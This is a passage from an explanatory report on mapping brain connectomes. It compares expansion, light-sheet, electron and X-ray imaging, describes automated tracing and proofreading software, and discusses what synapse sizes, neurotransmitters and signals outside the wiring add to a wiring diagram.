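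A whole brain would make an enormous gel. *Expanding boundaries*, a guide to the technique, identifies gel size as the main challenge because large gels strain both the microscopes and the software that stitches the images together. At 24-fold expansion, the highest that Collins and colleagues consider, a human brain could be over 3.5 metres long. Researchers would have to cut it up, and they note that little work has been done on reliable ways to do this before or after the tissue swells.

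### Faster light microscopes

LICONN's speed depends on its microscope, and faster microscopes exist. In light-sheet microscopy, a thin sheet of light enters the sample from the side and a camera photographs the whole lit plane at once. Expanded tissue suits this method because it is mostly water and therefore nearly transparent.

The Allen Institute's light-sheet microscope, ExA-SPIM, is among the fastest. *Expansion-assisted selective plane illumination microscopy for nanoscale imaging of centimeter-scale tissues* (Glaser, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2025) describes its design, which uses a lens and a camera sensor that electronics manufacturers use to find defects in products such as flat-panel displays. The lens focuses through 35 mm of liquid or gel and has a field of view about a hundred times larger than that of lenses typically used in biology. The microscope records up to 946 million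 voxels per second, 56 times as many as LICONN, and can image an entire expanded mouse brain without cutting it.

The large field comes with lower resolution. ExA-SPIM resolves 1.5 micrometres sideways and 3 micrometres in depth, or 375 and 750 nm after fourfold expansion. That is enough to follow single labelled neurons across a brain, but not to separate every axon in densely packed tissue. More expansion alone wouldn't fix this. At 24-fold, the microscope would still resolve only about 62 nm sideways, and reaching 20 nm would take 75-fold expansion, which would increase the sample's volume more than 400,000 times.

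Wang and colleagues came closer to the required resolution with a finer light sheet and a gel that dissolves under ultraviolet light. Their microscope images the top layer of the gel, dissolves it and moves on to the next, so the lens never has to look deep. Collins and colleagues report that the microscope imaged a mouse olfactory bulb, expanded twofold in each dimension to 259 mm³, in ten days. That is about 32 mm³ of original tissue, a rate of almost 1,200 mm³ per year. The voxels, at 28 × 28 × 67.5 nm in the original tissue, were small enough to reconstruct axons but too large to reconstruct some of the dendrites and synapses.

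Collins and colleagues then calculate that if the same microscope imaged tissue at 4.5-fold expansion, the voxels would shrink to about 12 × 12 × 30 nm and the speed would fall to about 106 mm³ per year. That is still some forty times faster than Zheng's projected microscopes, and it is the fastest route to a connectome in the comparison, but the resolution is doubtful. The microscope's pixels are 56 nm wide before correcting for expansion, several times smaller than the details visible light can ordinarily resolve. If its optical limit is around 250 nm, 4.5-fold expansion gives an effective resolution of about 55 nm, however small the pixels are. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that using voxel size as a stand-in for resolution gives a best case. Greater expansion with larger pixels might preserve the speed, but that combination would need to be tested separately.

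Their other two combinations pair existing light-sheet microscopes with 24-fold expansion and would image an estimated 2 to 4 mm³ per year. The optics are better established, but these estimates also assume that the gel swells evenly, that the dye stays bright when spread through thousands of times the volume, and that someone solves the cutting problem. Two of the three people who made the comparison have a stake in the field. Koene founded Carboncopies, and Todd Huffman is at E11 Bio, which develops molecular barcodes that light microscopes could read in expanded tissue.

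### X-rays

X-rays pass through millimetres or even centimetres of tissue, so in principle they can image deep inside a sample without it being cut into thin sections. Researchers record the sample from many angles and use a computer to reconstruct its three-dimensional structure, as in a hospital CT scan. Ordinary laboratory X-ray sources can show cell bodies and large nerve fibres. Finer detail requires a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces far more intense X-rays.

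Radiation damage limits the resolution. The required dose rises with the fourth power of the improvement in resolution, so making an image five times sharper takes 5⁴, or 625, times the dose. At high doses the tissue shifts, blurs and finally disintegrates.

Bosch and colleagues raised the X-ray dose that a sample could survive. They embedded mouse brain tissue in a resin developed for the nuclear and aerospace industries, cooled it below −178 °C, and used software to correct for the remaining movement. They scanned it by ptychography, in which a narrow X-ray beam steps across the sample and a computer reconstructs the image from the scattering pattern at each point. This gave a resolution of 38 nm in all directions.

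Because the X-rays left the tissue largely intact, the researchers could then image the same samples with an electron microscope and check what they had missed. In a sample that received a lower dose, people looking at the X-ray images found 65% of the synapses that the electron microscope showed, and 80% of the synapses they reported were real. Detection tended to be better in the 38 nm sample, but the researchers compared only 29 small volumes there. Segmentation software still wrongly split or merged some of the thinner fibres.

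Improving the resolution from 38 nm to 20 nm would take about 13 times the dose if the fourth-power rule holds. That would be roughly 3 × 10¹⁰ grays (a gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram), nearly three times the highest dose the tough resin is known to have withstood. Bosch and colleagues, however, cite theoretical estimates that the resin is already resistant enough for imaging a whole mouse brain below 20 nm.

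Sample size is the greater problem. The 38 nm sample measured about 10 × 10 × 5 micrometres, roughly 1,900 times smaller than LICONN's largest volume. As a rough estimate based on the study's slowest scan settings, measuring for 0.1 seconds at points half a micrometre apart, from about 1,200 angles, would take six to seven hours for a sample of that size, or less than 0.001 mm³ per year. Bosch and colleagues see the potential to image millimetre-sized samples within a few days, but imaging would have to be about 100,000 times faster than this estimate.

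Part of the improvement may come from better X-ray sources. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach* reports that an upgrade to the Swiss beamline behind these results will deliver a hundred times more X-rays, which could in principle make imaging a hundred times faster. The upgraded beamline received its first X-rays in July 2025. Larger samples are harder to image because parts of a thick sample fall out of focus, and because metal-stained tissue several millimetres thick needs more energetic X-rays, for which sources and detectors perform less well. One alternative is to cut slabs 10 to 50 micrometres thick and tilt them in the beam. Another X-ray method, holographic nanotomography, had already imaged a cube 100 micrometres wide, but at a resolution of around 100 nm. *Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography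 of metal-stained neuronal tissue* found that the two methods gave similar contrast and resolution on the same sample.

The best-known X-ray project, SYNAPSE, aims to map an entire human brain at a much coarser resolution of 300 nm. It is a coalition of synchrotrons in Asia, Australia and the Middle East. A conference abstract, *Synchrotron for Neuroscience* (2022), gives its imaging speed as 1 mm³ per minute, or about 500,000 mm³ per year if a beamline ran nonstop. At this resolution, thin axons would blur together, as they do under an ordinary light microscope. The map would show where cells are and where large bundles of fibres run, but not which neurons connect. By the fourth-power rule, going from 300 nm to 20 nm would take about 50,000 times the dose.

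This distinction is easy to miss in descriptions of the project. On its own page, SYNAPSE promises to reveal "the connections of this neuronal network". Stampfl, Liu and Hu (2022), in *SYNAPSE*, compare the planned maps to Google's, with detailed structural and functional information for selected regions. The schedule was ambitious even at 0.3 micrometres. The Star's 2020 headline was *Singapore scientists part of project to map the human brain by 2024*, but in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still described the whole-brain map as an aim. They add that the project's roadmap includes no plan to reach synaptic detail. Collins has proposed closing the gap by expanding the tissue before X-ray imaging, but the idea is still theoretical.

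### The methods compared

The speeds in this table are for one instrument and refer to original, unexpanded tissue. A speed marked "measured" is an average over a completed project. One marked "scaled up" is calculated from a shorter run, on the assumption that the instrument could keep up that pace all year.

| Method | Resolution or voxel size shown | Largest volume at that resolution | mm³ per instrument per year | Molecular labels | Main obstacle |
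|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission EM, automated | 4 × 4 × 40 nm voxels | 1 mm³ | 0.33, measured | Few | Lost or damaged sections |
| Scanning EM, 61 beams | 4 × 4 × 33 nm voxels | About 1 mm³ | 1.1, measured | Few | Cost of the instrument; damaged sections |
| Transmission EM with beam deflection | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 nm voxels | Not compared here | 2.5, projected | Few | Lost or damaged sections |
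| LICONN | 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth | 0.00095 mm³ | 1.3, scaled up from 6.5 hours | Yes | Expanding and cutting large samples |
| Light sheet with dissolving gel | 28 × 28 × 67.5 nm voxels | About 32 mm³ | 1,200, scaled up from 10 days | Yes | Misses some dendrites and synapses |
| Same microscope, 4.5-fold expansion | 12 × 12 × 30 nm voxels, hypothetical | None | 106, projected | Yes | Light may not resolve such small voxels |
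| ExA-SPIM, fourfold expansion | 375 nm sideways, 750 nm in depth | Whole mouse brain | About 285,000, projected from peak speed | Yes | Too coarse for dense wiring |
| X-ray ptychography | 38 nm | 0.0000005 mm³ | Under 0.001, estimated from scan settings | Few | Radiation damage; tiny samples |
| SYNAPSE | 300 nm | Human brain planned, in slices 2–3 mm thick | About 500,000, projected from stated speed | Few | Does not resolve synapses |

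## How do images become a wiring diagram, and what has been mapped?

An electron microscope produces greyscale pictures of cell outlines, but the pictures don't show which outlines belong to the same neuron. To turn them into a wiring diagram, researchers align the pictures into a single volume, use software to divide the volume into cells (segmentation), join the fragments that the software leaves, find the synapses, and correct the mistakes (proofreading). Software now does most of the tracing, but proofreading still limits how large a map can be.

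### From pictures to cells

Software first stitches together the overlapping pictures of each section. It then matches features in neighbouring sections and shifts or stretches the images until fibres run smoothly from one to the next. The MICrONS project aligned almost 28,000 images of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025). Mistakes at this stage cause errors in the tracing. In the fly brain images used in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, missing slices left branches unfinished and shifted slices produced false connections.

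For segmentation, Google developed flood-filling networks, which trace one cell at a time. The software picks a starting voxel inside a cell and marks it as almost certainly part of the object and the surrounding voxels as undecided. A neural network then takes in a small block of the image around that voxel, together with the current map of the object, and gives every voxel in the block a probability of belonging to the same cell. The probability should be high inside the cell and drop at the dark line of the membrane. Wherever the object reaches the edge of the block, the block moves in that direction and the network runs again, with its earlier output as part of the new input. When the block has nowhere left to move, the software saves the object and picks a new starting voxel in tissue not yet assigned to an object.

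The network learns to do this from volumes that people have already traced. According to Google Research's *Enabling modern connectomics*, flood-filling networks made automated tracing about ten times more accurate. But they need a lot of computing because they process the same tissue again for each cell that passes through it. A common alternative, which the MICrONS team used, is to estimate how likely each pair of nearby voxels is to lie in the same cell, and then group voxels by these scores.

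Both approaches make two kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, while a merge error joins two different neurons. In flood filling, a split occurs when the fill stops early, perhaps at a very thin stretch of axon or a badly stained section, and a merge occurs when it leaks through a faint or damaged membrane. Engineers usually tune the software to stop early, because joining two pieces is easier than separating two merged neurons. This leaves most neurons in many fragments, and a later program joins the ones that seem to belong together.

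Another network finds the synapses and records which cell lies on each side. Counting the synapses between every pair of cells then gives the wiring diagram. A tracing error can do much more damage than a missed synapse, which removes only one connection. If a split cuts off an axon branch with 200 synapses, the neuron loses all 200, even if the software detected each one correctly. A merge in the same place would assign all 200 to the wrong neuron.

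Proofreaders view the segments in three dimensions and look for signs of errors, such as an axon that stops in the middle of the tissue or a cell with two nuclei. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes how academics, professional proofreading teams and volunteers divided up this work for a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord. They started from the cell nuclei and extended each neuron outwards. Sensory neurons usually have their cell bodies outside the brain and cord, so the proofreaders started these from cross-sections of the nerves. They then worked through the fragments that belonged to no known neuron, starting with those that had the most outgoing synapses and stopping at those with 100. This approach recovers the most connections for the least work, but it leaves many small twigs unattached.

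### Why mammals are harder

Suppose tracing errors occur at random, at an average rate of r per millimetre of fibre. A neuron with L millimetres of fibre then has rL errors on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−rL). The table uses r = 0.1, or one error per centimetre.

| Neuron | Fibre length | Expected errors | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly neuron, assumed length | 1 mm | 0.1 | 90% |
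| Average axon in mouse cortex | 33 mm | 3.3 | 4% |
| One of the longest in a mouse | 500 mm | 50 | Effectively zero |

The average for the mouse is the 4 km of axon that NIH reports in the MICrONS sample divided by the sample's roughly 120,000 neurons. It is approximate because axons enter and leave the sample on all sides. The longest figure is from The Scientist's *Image of the Day*, which reports that some mouse neurons have fibres nearly half a metre long.

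At this rate, a fly brain of 140,000 neurons would contain about 14,000 errors, few enough for a team to fix. The MICrONS sample would contain 400,000 in its axons alone. A whole mouse brain would contain around 180 million, if the rest of the brain resembles the cortex. The error rate would have to be 500 times lower, or about one error in 5 metres, for a half-metre axon to have the same 90% chance as a fly neuron of being reconstructed without an error.

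Merges are especially harmful because they can chain together. If neuron A merges with B, and B merges with C, the software treats all three as one cell. If merges link neurons at random, a large cluster forms once the average neuron has more than one merge, and the cluster takes in a larger share of the neurons as merges become more common. If only a third of the errors in the mouse example were merges, the average neuron would have 1.1, just above that threshold.

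Even a low merge rate adds up over these distances. For *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, an expert reviewed 500 neurons, with 200 micrometres each of axon and dendrite, and found merges in six. If each neuron contributed just that much fibre, the rate is about one merge per 33 mm, or about 15 in a half-metre axon. The songbird's long-range axons also remained in fragments.

The mouse sample needed even more corrections than the example suggests. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,500 proofread cells in the MICrONS sample required more than a million edits, or roughly 700 per cell. It describes these as human edits, but the MICrONS project's main paper, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, includes semi-automated and automated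 proofreading among its methods, and notes that some of the cells are more complete than others. A whole mouse neuron would probably need more than 700 edits, because most long axons leave the sample before they end.

### Software that proofreads

In 2025, Google researchers and their collaborators introduced PATHFINDER, a system that automates much of the work of joining fragments. It starts from a flood-filling segmentation with many splits and few merges, and looks for possible joins between neighbouring fragments. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how SHAPE, a classifier within the system, evaluates each join. SHAPE receives a cloud of points from the surface of the combined fragments and estimates whether a real neuron could have that shape. Its training examples include pieces of real axons and impossible shapes that the developers made by sticking pieces of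 different axons together. PATHFINDER then searches for the set of joins that gives the most plausible neurons.

Shape is useful where the image is unclear. If two axons touch at a damaged membrane, the nearby voxels may not show whether they are connected, but joining them might produce a crossing or a sharp bend that axons rarely make.

The developers tested PATHFINDER on a volume of mouse cortex in which people had proofread every fibre, so they could count the splits and merges that remained. They report about a tenfold reduction in axon errors compared with the best earlier methods, and up to 84 times faster proofreading. The tenfold figure is better supported, because the speed-up is relative to earlier estimates of the work needed to proofread a whole mouse brain, which nobody has yet done by either method.

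The test also favoured PATHFINDER in some ways. Rieger and colleagues followed the original setup, which used 1,795 axons for training and another 263 for validation, all from the same volume. Tissue with different staining, lost sections or unfamiliar cell types could produce more errors. A sample small enough for people to check every fibre also contains only short stretches of the longest axons.

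Schons, writing for Asimov Press, gives the new proofreading speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If this means an hour of one person's work, a cubic millimetre would take about 14,900 hours, or over seven years at 2,000 hours a year, and a whole mouse brain of 450 to 500 mm³ would take 3,300 to 3,700 person-years. A later result from Google gives a similar total, which suggests that this reading is right. Rieger and colleagues trained a generative model, MoGen, to produce realistic pieces of neurons, and used it to supply a tenth of the impossible shapes in SHAPE's training data. This reduced the remaining errors by 4.4%, which they estimate would save 157 person-years of proofreading in a whole mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the number of errors, the full job would take about 3,600 person-years. However, Schons's figure and the 157 person-years may both come from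 the same Google estimates.

By these estimates, proofreading would still take a lot of human work. According to Rieger and colleagues, 157 person-years is already several times the proofreading budget for recent maps of insect brains. But proofreading may no longer be by far the largest expense. E11 Bio (2024) estimated that it made up over 95% of a project's cost, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues expect the newest software to reduce its cost to about that of imaging.

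Other groups are training software on the decisions of human proofreaders. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected more than 716,000 expert decisions about splits and merges from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps. A single model trained on these decisions reached human-level accuracy, and it is encouraging that the same model worked across four species. But a proofreader also has to find the places that need a decision, and even a small error rate matters across hundreds of millions of decisions. Brown and colleagues still call proofreading the rate-limiting step.

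### Labelling neurons with barcodes

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, gives each neuron a barcode made of proteins before imaging, which makes neurons easier to tell apart. Park and colleagues injected a mouse's hippocampus with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 proteins. Several viruses infect each neuron, so it makes a random subset of the proteins, which spread through its axon and dendrites. Since each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, possible barcodes.

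The researchers then expanded slices of the tissue fivefold. They stained a few of the proteins with fluorescent antibodies, imaged them, washed the antibodies out and repeated the process with other proteins, for 12 rounds in all. A computer assigned the colours in the published pictures according to the proteins in each neuron. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, compare the effect to adding colours to a black-and-white subway map, which makes it easier to follow one line through a crossing.

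PRISM's software first uses the barcodes during segmentation, when a change of barcode helps show where one neuron stops and its neighbour starts. Afterwards, it averages the barcode over each fragment and joins nearby fragments whose barcodes match, even across a gap. This works better for splits than for merges, because the two halves of a split neuron still have the same barcode, while a merged fragment has a mixture of two.

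Park and colleagues tested PRISM on about 10 million cubic micrometres of hippocampus, or 0.01 mm³, roughly ten times the largest LICONN volume. They report that the software could trace labelled neurons eight times further without an error than it could from a single fluorescent protein. The comparison was with the same light microscope images without barcodes, not with the best software for electron microscopy. In one test region, matching barcodes reduced a measure of split errors from 0.144 to 0.057, but the corresponding measure of merge errors rose from 0.010 to 0.029. Since merges are harder to repair, matching barcodes probably saved less human work than the drop in splits suggests.

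In addition, only 146 of the 298 cell bodies in the PRISM volume had at least one of the proteins, and 80% of those had a unique barcode. Software could therefore identify only about 40% of all the cells by barcode alone. Duplicate barcodes become more common as the number of cells grows. Simulations by Park and colleagues suggest that only about half of 5,000 labelled cells would have a unique barcode. Duplicates matter less when the software compares only fragments that lie close together, but a connectome still requires labels in nearly every cell. By the sampling rule given earlier, the 35 × 35 × 80 nm voxels were also too coarse to follow 50 nm axons. A higher expansion factor might solve that, but Park and colleagues did not test one.

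Barcodes may be most useful for reconnecting neurons across gaps in the images. When MICrONS lost sections, the team had to reconstruct the parts on either side separately, and it proofread only in the larger part. Barcodes might let software match the axons on the two sides. Park and colleagues reconnected neurons across real gaps of a few micrometres and simulated gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres. A few missing sections would leave a narrower gap than these.

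RNA can provide many more barcodes than 18 proteins can. In March 2026, Touchstone reported in *RNA barcodes enable high-speed mapping of connections in the brain* that researchers had used them to map connections among thousands of mouse neurons. But Park and colleagues point out that RNA barcodes don't fill the whole cell, so they can help show which neurons connect but can't outline a neuron's branches or help software follow them.

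### What has been mapped

The table lists the main maps at synaptic resolution. Models now run on some of them, particularly the worm and fly connectomes.

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Share of the brain | Share proofread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | About 5,000 chemical | Whole nervous system, pieced together from several worms | All, traced by hand |
| Female fly brain, 2024 | About 140,000 | About 50 million | Whole brain, without the nerve cord | All neurons, but not every twig |
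| Male fly central nervous system, 2026 | Over 166,000 | 125 million connections | Whole brain and nerve cord | All neurons, but not every twig |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | No final count | Whole brain | In progress |
| Mouse cortex (MICrONS), 2025 | About 120,000 | About 524 million | 0.2% | About 1%, to varying standards |
| Human cortex, 2024 | About 16,000 | About 150 million | 0.00007% | 0.65% (104 neurons) |

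The worm map took a decade according to *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026), or 16 years according to *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026). With better methods, researchers later completed eight worm connectomes in two years. The fly maps are the largest in which people have given every neuron some attention. In 2020, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of half of a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons and 21 million connections. Mapping the whole female brain took five years. The male map appeared in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

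Comparing maps of different flies makes it possible to separate common wiring from individual differences. Januszewski and Jain show a type of neuron with two extra branches in the male. But with only one male and a few females mapped, it is hard to tell which differences come from sex and which are ordinary variation.

Published synapse counts for the male fly range from 125 million connections to over 300 million synapses, probably because people count different things. A typical fly synapse has one sending site opposite several receiving sites, so it could count as one synapse or several. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, used software to attach about 200,000 loose fragments to neurons in the male fly map. This added 309,000 sending sites and 2.4 million receiving sites, or nearly eight receiving sites for each sending site.

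If the whole map had a similar ratio, there would be only about 40 million sending sites for 300 million receiving sites, so the figure of 125 million fits neither count. It most likely covers only the receiving sites for which researchers know the neuron on both sides. The rest would be on twigs that nobody has attached to a neuron. Both totals could then be right, but only about 40% of the receiving sites would appear in the wiring diagram. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes the map as fully proofread, which is true of the neurons and their main branches. Anyone building a model from it would still lack many of the smaller connections and would have to assume that they resemble the ones in the map.

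Zebrafish larvae will probably provide the first complete connectome of a vertebrate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that several teams have imaged the whole brain at synaptic resolution, and that segmentation is complete but proofreading is not. Januszewski and Jain say a fully proofread version is upcoming. Researchers have also recorded activity across one larva's brain before mapping its structure, and released a preliminary version of the combined data.

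The counts for MICrONS differ because some include cells that are not neurons. NIH reports over 200,000 cells, while Zanichelli and colleagues count about 120,000 neurons. The rest are mostly glia, which support neurons, along with blood vessel cells. NIH's announcement adds to the confusion by referring to "hundreds of thousands of neurons". Counts for the human sample also depend on whether they include other cells. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues) reports about 57,000 cells, of which only about 16,000 are neurons.

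Sources also differ on the human sample's share of the brain. One cubic millimetre out of 1.4 million is about 0.00007%, which agrees with Jain and Lichtman's rounder figure of one-millionth. A table in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey gives 0.000001%, but this must be a mistake, because it would imply a human brain of 100 litres.

The mouse and human samples are much less complete as circuits than the fly maps, even though the mouse sample has more synapses. A fly's neurons begin and end inside the mapped volume, apart from those that run to the body. In a cubic millimetre of cortex, many axons come from cell bodies outside the sample, and many others leave it before reaching their targets. Proofreading cannot show where these axons came from or where they went. Current projects aim to map 10 mm³, or 2 to 3%, of the mouse brain, which would keep more of the local circuits intact but still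 cut most of the long-range connections.

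## What does a still image of a brain leave out?

A computer can't run a wiring diagram as it stands. One of the simplest equations for a neuron's voltage shows what is missing:

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i relative to its resting level, and sⱼ(t) is the signal from neuron j at time t. The weight wᵢⱼ is how strongly neuron j affects neuron i, and is positive for an excitatory connection and negative for an inhibitory one. The time constant τᵢ determines how quickly the voltage returns to rest. The neuron spikes when Vᵢ crosses a threshold.

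A perfect connectome shows which weights are zero, because those pairs of neurons share no synapse. It doesn't directly give the time constants, the thresholds, or the size or sign of the other weights. The equation also omits signals that travel outside the wiring, and it treats the weights as fixed, although brains learn by changing them. Modellers have to measure all this in living tissue or infer it from structure. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem, but some parts of it are much closer to being solved than others.

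### The strength of a synapse

A spike in one neuron usually changes the voltage of the next very little. In *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* (2023), de Kock and Feldmeyer found a median response of 0.5 millivolts (mV) in recordings from pairs of connected excitatory neurons in the cortex. The figure ranges from 0.1 to 1.4 mV depending on the types of neuron connected, so weights can differ by a factor of 14 before allowing for differences between individual synapses.

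An image might show some of this variation, because a larger synapse has room for more vesicles on the sending side and more receptors on the receiving side. The University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength* describes a direct test by Simone Holler and colleagues (2021). They inserted glass electrodes into two neighbouring neurons in a slice of mouse cortex, made one fire and measured the response in the other. They also filled both cells with dye, traced the branches under a light microscope and marked every place where the cells touched. They then used an electron microscope to find and measure the synapses at those places. They found that larger synapses produced stronger responses.

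An earlier study of cat visual cortex, *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers*, discusses recordings from rats in which one cell's response to another varied 20-fold but correlated only weakly with the number of synapses between them. Simulations suggested that the variation came mainly from differences in release probability, the chance that a spike makes a synapse release any neurotransmitter. The researchers could not test whether synapse size explained the variation, because the stain in those experiments obscured the thickened membranes that show how large a synapse is. The two explanations may be compatible, since larger synapses also tend to release neurotransmitter more reliably.

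The relationship between a synapse's size and its strength might not be the same everywhere in the brain. *Structure–function relation of the developing calyx of Held synapse in vivo* reports signs of a mismatch between the two at a giant synapse in the auditory brainstem. Modellers would therefore have to calibrate size against strength separately for each major class of synapse, using recordings like Holler's.

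Small random errors in the weights may not matter much. If 1,000 equally strong synapses are active at once and each weight is off by a random 20%, the total is off by only about 20%/√1,000, or 0.6%. But errors in the same direction don't cancel, so miscalibrating a whole class of synapses would do more damage than measuring individual ones imprecisely.

A scan has to measure weak synapses as well as strong ones, judging by a ferret study cited in *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute*. In that study, a neuron's preferences depended on the combined weight of all the synapses active at the same time, and the strong inputs alone did not predict them. In mouse visual cortex, strong connections tend to join neurons that respond to similar images, which suggested that a few strong inputs might determine when a cell fires. If they did, modellers would need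 accurate weights only for those inputs.

### How many bits does a synapse hold?

How precisely a scan must measure each synapse depends on how precisely the brain sets its strength. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated this precision from the pairs of synapses that one axon occasionally forms on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and sit on the same stretch of the receiving cell, so they have nearly the same history. If the brain sets synapses precisely, the two should end up the same size.

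The researchers reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres and found ten pairs of synapses that one axon had made on the same dendrite. They added seven more pairs from two other rats. In a typical pair, the standard deviation of the two spine volumes was 8.3% of their mean. For synapses that one axon made on different dendrites, it was 39%, and those synapses were no more alike than random pairs.

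Among the paired spines, volumes varied 60-fold. To count how many distinct sizes fit into that range, Bartol and colleagues assumed that each size spreads out in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.3%. They spaced the curves so that an observer could assign a spine to the right one 69% of the time, which is a common threshold in studies of perception. Under this rule, each size is about 17% larger than the one below it, so the number of sizes is

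N = ln 60 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26

Telling 26 sizes apart takes log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits per synapse.

The exact number of sizes depends on choices in the analysis. With a stricter threshold of 76%, the count falls to 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block with a method that sorts spines into separate bins. They put the variation within a pair at 12%, which makes sizes harder to tell apart, but they also included unpaired spines, which widened the range of volumes to 163-fold. The two changes nearly cancelled out, and they counted 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. Because some sizes are more common than others, the average information is 4.1 bits, slightly less than log₂ 24.

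Synapses in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, hold less information. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, a workshop paper by Samavat et al. (2022), reports 5 distinguishable synapse sizes there, or 2 bits. Half an hour after the researchers stimulated the synapses to strengthen them, there were 10 sizes, or 3 bits.

These figures describe what someone with a microscope could tell apart, which may be more than the brain can use. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes this distinction and points out that the wiring also stores information. If an axon could form a synapse with any of ten dendrites, the one it connects to carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. A connectome captures this information even if every synaptic weight in it is wrong.

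Synapse strengths are harder to measure than to store, since each needs only 5 of the 100 bits per synapse allowed in the earlier estimate. The median spine head in the hippocampal sample has a volume of 0.018 cubic micrometres, equal to that of a sphere about 325 nm in diameter. An error of a single 20 nm voxel in that diameter changes the volume by about 20%, more than the variation within a pair. Software can reduce the error to less than one voxel by averaging over the whole surface, but a scan just fine enough to trace axons could still lose some of the information in spine sizes.

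### Chemistry

Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on the neurotransmitter that the sending cell releases and the receptors on the receiving cell. In mammals, experts can usually tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses in electron microscope images by the shape of the vesicles or the symmetry of the membranes, but they can't do this in flies.

Software can often identify a synapse's neurotransmitter from an electron microscope image. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to choose between six transmitters, using image cubes 640 nm wide, each centred on a synapse. The synapses belonged to neurons in the fly brain images whose transmitter other researchers had already identified with genetic or antibody methods. On neurons it had not seen in training,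 the network was right for 87% of synapses. Taking the most common prediction across each neuron's synapses gave the right transmitter for 94% of neurons.

The second figure would be close to 100% if errors were independent, because a vote among 30 or more synapses that are each 87% reliable would almost never fail. A failure rate of 6% means that the errors cluster in particular neurons, so more synapses per neuron won't fix them. For instance, the software predicted that Kenyon cells, which fly brains use to store memories of smells, release dopamine. They actually release acetylcholine, and *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes overwriting the prediction by hand. The software did worst on serotonin. Across the known serotonin cell types, it got only 33% right in one brain and 38% in another, probably because it had few examples to learn from.

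The vote also assumes that each neuron releases only one of the six transmitters, but some release two, and many also release neuropeptides. Flies have about 53 neuropeptides and peptide hormones, and *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* notes that no robust method exists for detecting their effects.

Even correctly identifying a neuron's transmitter doesn't establish whether the neuron excites or inhibits its target. Acetylcholine excites many neurons, but in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) recorded a worm neuron that releases acetylcholine and inhibits its target, which has an unusual receptor that lets chloride into the cell. An electron microscope can't distinguish this receptor from an excitatory one.

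Antibody labels can identify receptors, which is the best argument for using expansion microscopy even where electron microscopy traces axons better. But each additional set of proteins requires another round of staining and imaging, so researchers must decide in advance which proteins matter. They can't rescan the brain if they choose wrongly.

Eckstein and colleagues found that fly neurons that develop together mostly use the same fast transmitter. If receptors are similarly consistent within each cell type, researchers could save work by measuring them once per type and looking them up afterwards. This would give typical values but miss any differences that experience had produced at individual synapses.

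It is hard to say how much a model loses when its connectome lacks gap junctions. In the worm, matching neurons on the left and right sides are often connected by gap junctions. Randi and colleagues found that these pairs were eight times more likely than random pairs to influence each other. But paired neurons also have similar wiring and express similar genes, so the gap junctions may explain only part of the difference.

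It is also unclear whether a model needs to include glia. An image shows where these cells are but not the chemical signals they send. Bartol and colleagues compared spines in their hippocampal block that touched a glial cell with spines that had none nearby, and found no difference in their size distributions. This suggests that a modeller could estimate the strengths of those synapses without knowing where the glia are, but it doesn't show that a brain would behave normally without glia.

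### Signals that bypass the wiring

Neurons can also release chemicals that drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor. A wiring diagram would not show this link between neurons that share no synapse. The worm is a good animal for testing how much this matters, because its connectome is complete and a microscope can record activity in nearly its whole brain at once.

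Randi and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. They held each worm still, aimed a laser at one neuron at a time, and recorded the rest of the head for 30 seconds before stimulating the next. By combining data from 113 worms, they covered 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

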